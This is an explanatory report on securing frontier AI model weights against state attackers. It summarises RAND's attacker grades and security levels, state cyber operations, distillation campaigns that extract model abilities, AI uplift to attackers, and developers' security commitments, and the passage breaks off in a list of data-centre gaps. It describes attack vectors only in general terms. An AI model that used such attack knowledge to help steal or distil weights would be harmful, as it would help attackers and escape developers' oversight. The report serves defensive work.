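# Protecting frontier AI model weights from state attackers: step-by-step hardening and preparation years ahead

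## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first choose an architecture, which is the plan for how the model turns an input into an output. Training then adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in that plan until the outputs are good. These numbers contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

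Developers commonly store each number, or parameter, in two bytes, so the file for a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. A portable drive can hold that much.

The weights of a working model are harder to protect than a single file because they exist in many places at once. During training, they sit in the memory of the training cluster, the thousands of linked chips that do the computing, and the software regularly saves a copy (a checkpoint) so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Once the model is in use, each inference server, a machine that answers users' requests, needs all or part of the weights. Researchers who fine-tune or examine the model also want access, and some copies end up on staff machines unless a rule forbids it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) list five environments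 that a developer has to protect: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

Training a frontier model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A competitor needs chips, training data and know-how to reproduce such a model, while a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run it. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions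 and monitoring, which apply only on the developer's service.

A state that steals weights still needs enough chips to run them, and chips can be scarce. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Running a finished model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training one, so such a shortage probably makes stolen weights more attractive to a state, even though it limits how widely the state could use them.

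The owner cannot undo a theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. How long a stolen copy keeps its value is disputed.

A model's weights, its architecture and the algorithmic insights behind it are all worth stealing. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than the rest. An architecture contains much less information, many more people have to know it, and an engineer can memorise it. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are similarly hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate framework for them, which leaves each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

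### Five grades of attacker

The protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describe each grade by the largest effort it includes.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
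| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

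OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, such as a senior researcher with few resources and a valid login. Nevo and colleagues group these very different attackers because robust defence against either requires a similar investment. The top two grades describe operations, and the same state can run both. A leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, with legal cover and access to communications infrastructure, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of targets it wants most. Publicly documented state operations are a poor guide to either grade, since many of the national-security experts Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced attacks they knew of had never become public.

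### Thirty-eight ways in

The RAND team then asked what an attacker of each grade could do. They compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts described uses that remain secret. The 32 experts included government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. The team rounded their opinions to scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance that a single operation using the method succeeds, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The vectors fall into nine categories, listed here with one example each.

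| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw its maker does not know of | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering: tricking staff into giving access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | A deliberate backdoor in a security product | 1 | 2 | 2 |
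| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | A second copy of the data with weaker protection | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific vectors (5) | Distillation: training a new model on the target's outputs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampering with equipment or services the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
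| Human intelligence (5) | Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The experts scored each attack against an average technology company with ordinary security, adding a specific defence where the attack consists of beating one. They counted an attack as a success if it moved the attacker materially closer to the weights, so the scores are not the chances of losing them. A real theft would usually chain several vectors together. The scores are least certain for state attackers, where the stakes are highest, because the experts agreed far less about states than about criminals. They differed especially over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and over whether attackers have zero-days at scale.

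The AI-specific scores may now be the most outdated, as Nevo and colleagues warned they could be. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. This method copies only some of a model's abilities, but it requires no access to the weights, so better security for the weights would not have stopped it.

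### Five levels of defence

Each attacker grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional opportunists, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording changes at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for that level, uses nearly the same wording.

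Theft remains possible under all of these definitions. A defence that is "likely" to stop an attack can still fail, and the chance of at least one failure rises with repeated attempts. If a defence stops 95 percent of attempts by attackers of a certain grade, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 20 attempts is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The SL5 definition is hedged even more heavily. "Most" means that some top-priority operations would succeed, and "plausibly be claimed" refers to what a reasonable expert could maintain, which is weaker than a measured result. Using "SL5" as shorthand for "safe from states" therefore overstates the protection it describes.

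Experts disagree about how hard the top levels are to reach. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Attackers' budgets grow unevenly from one grade to the next, by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100. More important, the kinds of attack also change. Nine of the 38 vectors have the lowest score for every attacker up to OC3 and a higher one for states (the RAND text gives eight, but the scores in its table show nine). They include armed break-in, military takeover, side-channel attacks, the defeat of physical locks and tamper-resistant hardware, and the placing of an agent on the staff. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these attacks.

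From OC4 to OC5, none of the 15 vectors in the first four categories, which cover conventional hacking, rises by more than one point. Six vectors in other categories rise by two: reaching an air-gapped network, evading physical access controls, armed break-in, and three of the five that rely on human intelligence. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since many hacking methods already score 5, the maximum, at OC4. Even so, a company at SL4 cannot expect to reach SL5 by doing more of what it already does.

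Stronger attacks require different kinds of defence. At SL1, a company gets much of its protection from modern cloud services and standard security products. SL2 mainly requires applying the fundamentals everywhere, and doesn't cover insider threats. From SL3 on, the company must assume that the attacker has unexpected access or abilities, so it reduces the ways to reach the weights and puts at least two independent layers of security around them. At SL4, it no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, enforces limits on outgoing data in hardware, and has four independent layers. SL5 requires eight layers and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. Except where a model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection.

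In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful about protecting finished models while they run. It proposes running them in data centres behind one-way data links, and argues that proven technology is enough to build these centres today. They would require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training and research, where developers change the model constantly, would still need a solution.

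### Measures that take months and measures that take years

Costs rise steeply from level to level, so RAND generally advises a company to have one level working well before it spends on the next. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to identify the higher-level measures that cannot be hurried and start them while it is still finishing the lower ones.

An incremental measure is a defence that a company can add to its existing systems within weeks or months, such as withdrawing access from employees who don't need to touch the weights or moving scattered copies onto a few monitored servers. Nevo and colleagues included both in their 2024 list of urgent priorities. They thought most of the list was feasible within about a year, and observed that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented it.

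A long-lead measure takes years because it depends on construction, chip design or trained and vetted staff. Examples include a data centre built from the start around a completely isolated network, and an AI chip that protects the weights even from its host computer. Nevo and colleagues suggested five years as an illustration of how long the critical measures against the strongest attackers might take. More money can shorten some of this work, but a customer cannot add a security feature to a chip after the design is finished, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chip makers before the architecture is settled.

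Some defences have a fast and a slow version. A company can limit outgoing data almost at once with a software setting, but RAND expected a physical limit, which holds even if an attacker controls the software, to take much longer. RAND put confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the machine's own operator during processing, on its near-term list but warned that it would be harder than the other items.

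People who accept this framework still disagree about what to do. One position is to harden existing systems step by step, starting with the measures that stop the most likely attacks soonest. A second is to begin the slow work now, before anyone is certain it will be needed, so that a company could reach SL5 soon after deciding to. A third is not to build defences on this scale, because its supporters believe the expense and slower research would outweigh the protection. RAND's advice combines the first two. Nevo and colleagues took no side on the third, but described a lively debate over how far different models need securing, "if at all".

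## What the most capable state attackers can do

People who disagree about how heavily to protect model weights mostly agree on what the strongest attackers can do. Their view is based on a few state operations that governments, security companies and journalists have described publicly. Five of these operations each show an ability that ordinary company security does not stop. The table matches each one to the closest attack vector in RAND's 2024 list. The last three columns give RAND's scores, with 5 for the attacks most likely to succeed.

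| Operation | Ability | Time before discovery | Closest RAND vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Crossing an air gap | About three years | Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SolarWinds | Corrupting a supplier's updates | About nine months | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Storm-0558 | Forging logins with a stolen key | About a month | Access to secret material undermining a protocol | 2 | 2 | 3 |
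| Interception of shipped hardware | Altering equipment before delivery | Not publicly known | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Salt Typhoon | Long residence in telecom networks | About three years | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |

### Five documented operations

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Security researchers found it in 2010 and later identified a version that was circulating in 2007. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this. The operation combined several of RAND's vectors. Stuxnet used at least four zero-days, and Yahoo News reported that a mechanic carried the software into the plant on a USB device. According to the same reporting, the attackers set up several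 front companies to get the mechanic inside, and broke into five vendors first.

So the air gap worked as a network barrier, but a person physically crossed it. Other states have also worked on ways to cross air gaps. RAND reports that the security company ESET counted 17 families of malware built for this purpose over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top-secret networks detect unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

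Stuxnet is weaker evidence about theft than about entry, because its makers needed to get a small program in, while a weight thief has to get terabytes out. But it is direct evidence about sabotage. A state that cannot steal a rival's model may still want to damage it, so Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect a model's integrity and availability as well as its secrecy.

In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, attackers reached their targets through a supplier. They hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then went deeper into a much smaller group of companies and federal agencies. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon among the organisations affected, along with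 CISA, the agency that helps to protect the US government's civilian networks. Once inside, the attackers forged login tokens (the digital passes that show a service who a user is) for Microsoft's cloud. The updates went out from March, and the security company FireEye uncovered the campaign in December while investigating a break-in of its own. Installing updates promptly is sound advice against most attackers, but in this case it let the malicious code in.

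A China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. The group used the key to forge tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted, and in May 2023 it began using them to enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. The US State Department noticed in June. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

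RAND classifies this case as a supply chain attack, where states score 5, but stealing the key fits a different vector, which scores only 2 at OC4 and 3 at OC5. Both classifications make sense, because experts thought even a state would find it hard to obtain such a secret, but an attacker who has one can enter the systems of many customers who made no mistake. An AI company that relies on a cloud provider's login system is exposed to the same risk.

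Most evidence of states intercepting hardware concerns American operations. An internal NSA document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014, describes staff diverting shipments of network equipment, fitting them with surveillance implants and sending them on to the customer. Nobody has published how long the recipients failed to notice. In a related case, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and RAND recounts that they used it to read classified information from dozens of countries over many decades.

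RAND's score for supply-chain attacks probably overstates criminals' ability to tamper with hardware, because it covers everything a company buys, from chat software to chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separated software from hardware in RAND's later study of algorithmic insights. Their experts thought that even amateurs could often exploit the software supply chain, but that tampering with hardware takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, which weaker attackers rarely have.

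Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, entered the networks of several American telecom companies. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The press first reported the intrusions in autumn 2024, and a joint advisory by American and allied agencies in August 2025 dated the wider campaign to at least 2021.

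According to the same advisory, the intruders relied on known flaws, and investigators had seen no zero-days. RAND gives attacks on unpatched software a 4 even for a lone professional at OC2, so the choice of target and the patience to stay there for years, rather than the method of entry, set Salt Typhoon apart as a state operation. Access to a telecom carrier is useful for stealing weights because a developer that moves them between sites sends them over a carrier's lines. RAND lists capturing weights in transit as one possible use of a wiretap.

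### What a state has before it starts

A leading state can try many methods against the same target, and has usually paid for them already. Fixing the weakness in each of these cases separately, by checking updates, guarding keys and inspecting deliveries, may therefore not be enough to protect a company.

A criminal group can afford some zero-days, which RAND reports sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million each, but a state can gather them in bulk. Chinese law, as RAND describes it, requires anyone who finds a new flaw to tell the government before telling the product's maker, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. RAND treats having many zero-days as a different kind of threat from having a few. Monitoring software and a second layer of defence can catch an attacker with two, because the attacker will probably meet some obstacle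 for which neither works. An attacker with 50 may have one for every layer, including the monitoring software. These stocks also expire slowly. A 2017 RAND study put the median time between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider detecting it at five years.

States may also know techniques that nobody has published. Academic researchers described differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it then. The example is old, but it is one of the few that have become public, and it supports RAND's description of OC5 attackers as years ahead of open research.

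The scale of staff and spending is harder to estimate. RAND collected several figures: American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020, and a former FBI director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. These figures come from leaks, budgets and testimony, they count different things, and some of the officials who gave them had an interest in making the threat look large. They do support the narrower point that a state that already owns an exploit can reuse it for almost no money, though each use risks revealing it. Security teams often ask how much an attacker would have to spend to break in, and might answer that an exploit for taking over a Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state that already has one doesn't have to pay that again.

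### Which attackers can do what

RAND's full table scores all 38 attack vectors for each grade of attacker. Counting the scores shows roughly how many more options the more capable attackers have.

| Grade | Vectors with at most a 20 percent chance | Vectors with more than a 60 percent chance | Of those, more than 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
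| OC4 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| OC5 | 0 | 29 | 20 |

The counts treat all vectors as equal, which they aren't, and are as uncertain as the scores they are based on, but they still show how an attacker's options grow with capability. For a lone professional, only two methods are more likely than not to work: attacking outdated software and tricking staff. For a criminal syndicate or an insider, thirteen are. At OC4, only a military takeover of the building remains close to hopeless.

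At OC5, a defence might still hold against the nine of the 38 vectors that score 3 or less. These include breaking the encryption or login system itself, planting a deliberate backdoor in a security product, getting past tamper-resistant hardware, and reading secrets from electromagnetic and other leaks. Experts gave the strongest attackers at best about an even chance of succeeding with each. This helps explain why proposals for the highest levels depend heavily on encryption and specialised hardware. But a single layer with an even chance of failing is poor protection, and an attacker will first look for a way around it.

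A low score can also mean that an attacker is unwilling to try, because RAND asked the experts to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk as well as whether it was able to attack. Military takeover scores only 2 at OC5 because states fear retaliation. RAND observes that a state's armed forces would not find it very difficult to seize a data centre, and that soldiers did so across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. If governments come to see a particular model as decisive for their security, they could become more willing to attack even if the data centre's defences have not changed.

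All of this assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that a company has a much harder task if its own government is willing to use state power against it, since that government can send officers to its offices.

### The public record on stolen weights

None of the five operations took the weights of an AI model. In 2024, RAND counted only two losses of leading models, the Meta and Mistral leaks, and neither looks like the work of a state. In both cases, the weights appear to have leaked through someone with authorized access.

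Those leaks became known because someone posted the files online, which a state would have no reason to do. It could run the stolen model on its own machines, for its own analysts or researchers. Copying the files would leave the originals in place, so the victim might never find out. A company that did find out might tell only its government.

The lack of known state thefts also proves little because the models most worth stealing have existed for only a few years. According to RAND, most well-resourced groups that break into networks and stay there go undiscovered for years. A theft in 2024 or 2025 could easily remain hidden today, as Salt Typhoon's intrusions did for about as long.

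The lack of any publicly known theft of a frontier model should barely change anyone's estimate of whether one has happened, if most such thefts stay hidden. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 20 percent, and thinks one such theft in ten would have become public by now. The chance of a theft that stayed hidden is 0.20 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and the chance of no theft is 80 percent. If no case has come to light, the probability of a theft is therefore 18 / (18 + 80), or about 18 percent. If half of such thefts became public, it would be 11 percent. The initial 20 percent is invented, but the low rate of discovery is closer to the evidence, because few of the state attacks known to RAND's experts became public.

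Outsiders cannot check what those experts know, and people can use secret evidence to justify almost any level of alarm. The lack of public reports of theft is fair evidence that criminals do not often steal weights, since they would probably sell them, demand a ransom or publish them. States may also have stolen little because they had easier options. They can learn much by querying a model through its public service, which American agencies accuse several Chinese companies of doing. The public record therefore cannot show either that weights are safe from states or that states have taken them.

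### How AI moves weaker attackers up the scale

In 2024, RAND defined its grades of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. AI systems that can do part of a skilled attacker's work make budget a less reliable guide to ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure how quickly this is happening by tracking the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which means task length would grow about 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above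 both trends.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results for ten attempts at each.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
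|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success reported |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's account in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

The gap between the two models on The Last Ones could be chance, because they had only ten attempts each. Six successes are statistically consistent with a true success rate of about 30 to 80 percent, and three with about 10 to 60 percent. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow and says it is unclear whether the two newest models mark a faster trend. A simulation also can't show whether the same model would escape notice in a company whose security staff are looking for it.

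The tests' most important limit is that they start after the attacker has a foothold in the network. They measure what RAND calls expanding illegitimate access, where it scores a lone professional (OC2) at 3 and a criminal syndicate (OC3) at 5. A capable model might close roughly that gap. Weaker attackers were already fairly good at getting the first foothold. In 2024 RAND gave OC2 a 4 for social engineering and noted that language models were starting to automate the writing of targeted phishing messages. Together, these findings suggest that a single skilled person with a strong model could soon attack a network about as well as the ten professionals who define OC3. This inference combines two separate sets of evidence, and no published test has run both halves of such an attack against a real company.

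Higher levels of attacker capability are harder to reach, because a model can write code and search a network but does not give its user front companies, an agent inside a chip factory, legal protection or decades of access to telecom equipment. Stuxnet, for example, needed a mechanic as well as code. An attacker who improves only at hacking would therefore gain most in the parts of RAND's table that cover software and credentials, and much less in those that cover buildings and people.

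States benefit from AI tools as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. If a shortage of skilled staff limits how many OC4 operations a leading state can run, models that do part of the staff's work would let it run more, and a developer that had expected an occasional serious attempt would face more of them. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain. A defence matched to one grade of attacker in 2024 may now face that level of skill from people with a tenth of the budget.

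## The case for hardening existing systems step by step

One argument for hardening existing systems first is that ordinary security can stop attackers with the skills of a criminal syndicate. If AI tools give small groups those skills, such attackers will make up more of the people who try to steal weights.

The case for step-by-step hardening applies to states too. Nevo and colleagues expect most of a leading state's operations to fall below OC5. Capable attackers also use easy methods when these work, as Salt Typhoon did when it entered telecom networks through known flaws. If a company has fixed its known flaws, the same attacker has to use a zero-day or recruit an employee, and either raises the risk of discovery.

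Higher levels of security also need the same foundations as the lower ones. A data centre with no outside connection still has people who bring in software and equipment. If any one of them can copy the weights to a drive without a second person's approval, the isolation keeps out hackers but doesn't protect against someone who takes a bribe. Even the SL5 standard builds on existing practice. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on the standard by its first author, Lisa Thiergart, and describes it as an "overlay", which is a set of changes and additions to an existing list of security controls.

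Today's gaps appear to be large, although developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If she was roughly right, a typical frontier company could not yet reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.

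Early measures are also useful whether or not SL5 is ever needed. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights protects an expensive product from criminals, and the company would need the same rule if SL5 became urgent next year. A purpose-built data centre is fully useful only if SL5 is needed, and only once it is finished. In the meantime, today's models run on existing systems.

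In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of two "moonshot" security projects, one of them a mock research environment under extreme security, from 15 May to 30 September. It explained in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it wanted to speed up the hardening of its existing systems, where it expected a greater safety benefit. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic knows its own weaknesses better than outsiders do, so its decision is useful evidence about priorities. But isolation would slow its research, so it also had a commercial reason to prefer hardening.

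### The main measures and the attacks they stop

Together, the RAND team's 2024 priorities and Anthropic's October 2024 security plan cover seven basic measures. Each stops a common attack, but a more capable attacker could get around it.

| Measure | Attack it mainly stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Theft of a forgotten or poorly protected copy | A break-in at one of the remaining sites |
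| Narrow access interfaces | An intruder with a researcher's login downloading the file | A flaw in the interface, or an administrator's login |
| Hardware login keys | Fake login pages that collect passwords | Forged login tokens, as in the Storm-0558 case |
| Approval by two people | One bribed or hacked employee exporting the weights | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't check |
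| Lists of permitted software | Malware on staff computers | Malicious code inside an approved program, as at SolarWinds |
| Monitoring | An intruder exploring the network for months | Machines that keep no logs, or an intruder who alters them |
| Outside attack tests | Attacks through mistakes the company hasn't noticed | Methods that the testers don't know |

A narrow interface works because most researchers never need the weight file. They need to question a model, fine-tune it or examine its internal activity, and a server that holds the weights can do all of this and return only the results. An intruder who steals a researcher's login can then do only what the researcher can do, which does not include copying the file. Some unusual experiments need access that the interface does not support, and every exception a company makes for them partly restores the risk of theft.

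A hardware login key is a small device that proves who the user is by signing a message tied to the website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so any signature it collects is useless on the real site. Fake login pages are a form of social engineering, which is one of the attacks most likely to succeed. The key does not stop an attacker who persuades an employee to do something harmful after logging in.

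Two-person approval guards against that employee. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early post, proposed making two-party controls a condition of government contracts. In 2024, the company planned to remove all standing access to the weights. An employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive temporary access with only the permissions the task needed.

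These measures protect far more in combination. Suppose 50 people can each export the weights alone, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of winning over any given person or taking over that person's account. The chance of getting at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39 percent. If an export requires two of the 50, the chance of getting enough people falls to 9 percent. If the company also cuts the group to ten people, that chance falls to 0.4 percent.

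The 1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person acts independently. A state could target two close friends or attack the approval software instead. The calculation therefore overstates the strength of the defence most against the most capable attackers, but it shows why a company can gain a lot from two changes that need no new building or chip.

A staff computer with a list of permitted software can run only programs that the company has approved, which blocks even harmful programs that nobody has seen before. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs that it recognises as harmful, so a new one may get past it.

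Monitoring is harder, because a large company produces far more log entries than its staff can read. One remedy in Anthropic's 2024 plan is to leave fake model weights on the network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. Outside testers can then check whether anyone responds to the alarm. Anthropic planned to have them imitate dishonest employees and corrupted suppliers as well as hackers. Software limits on how fast data can leave the network are another useful step.

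### What companies have committed to

Companies mostly decide for themselves which of these measures to adopt. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and found that most such efforts to manage risk were still voluntary. Anthropic has published several versions of its framework, so outsiders can see how its security promises have changed.

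Anthropic first applied its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started the work before any of its models required it, because it expected that one soon might. The report describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation, lists of permitted software and preliminary limits on outgoing data. These controls mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers.

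In the same month, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote in its policy. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the revised version excludes all sophisticated insiders. SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet the revised standard and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. In an earlier version, Anthropic expected that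 it would have to protect its weights against theft by states if AI research sped up dramatically.

Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This reasoning applies better to a pause than to weight security, because a company that keeps its weights from a state denies that state at least one model, whatever its competitors do. The benefit shrinks if the state can steal an equally good model elsewhere, so protection against states is worth most at the company with the best model. Version 3.4 partly reflects this. In it, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

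In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It does not publish the full list because the details could help attackers. In October 2026 it added physical security at data centres and the security of its computing platform, since it is building more of its own data centres. Separately, by 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including staff or models that behave suspiciously.

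The policy describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make good arguments for safety and then decides for itself which arguments are good. Anthropic does report when it changes a goal or misses a date, which is how outsiders know about the May 2026 decision, but they can't tell how much protection a completed goal adds.

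In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, rising to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework from the same year listed types of control that a model with "High" capability would need, such as access limits, monitoring and outside audits, without tying them to a RAND level.

### What outsiders have checked

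Independent checks on weight security are limited. Anthropic's policy requires a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but that review does not assess how well the protections work. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it must have an outsider review the report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

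The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review at other times. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. That report did contain a review by Anthropic's own model. The company gave the model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code for this purpose, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A review with that much access might find problems an outside reviewer would miss, but the model is not independent of the company that trained it.

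METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had covered weight security outside that section, in an appendix of about two pages.

Some gaps are public anyway. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary that shares its name with the company's document, notes that the after-the-fact review of logs still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. A company could meet every other item in the table of measures and still miss an intruder whose activity falls outside that review.

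Suppliers are a further problem. The forum essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies whose machines hold them. It concludes that Anthropic had probably broken an earlier promise to withstand corporate spies, because staff at those companies might be able to reach the weights. That conclusion depends on how one reads a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, and on cloud security that its author could not inspect. But a developer can keep fewer copies of the weights and require two approvals for every export, and still have little control over an administrator at another company.

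### Standards for AI data centres

Without a shared standard, each company decides what counts as hardened. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. The think tank found that these standards remain sound for ordinary data centres but that nobody designed them for AI training. It identified six gaps:

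- Most security tools inspect traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. In a training cluster the heaviest traffic runs between the chips, over special networks that offer no point at which to inspect it.
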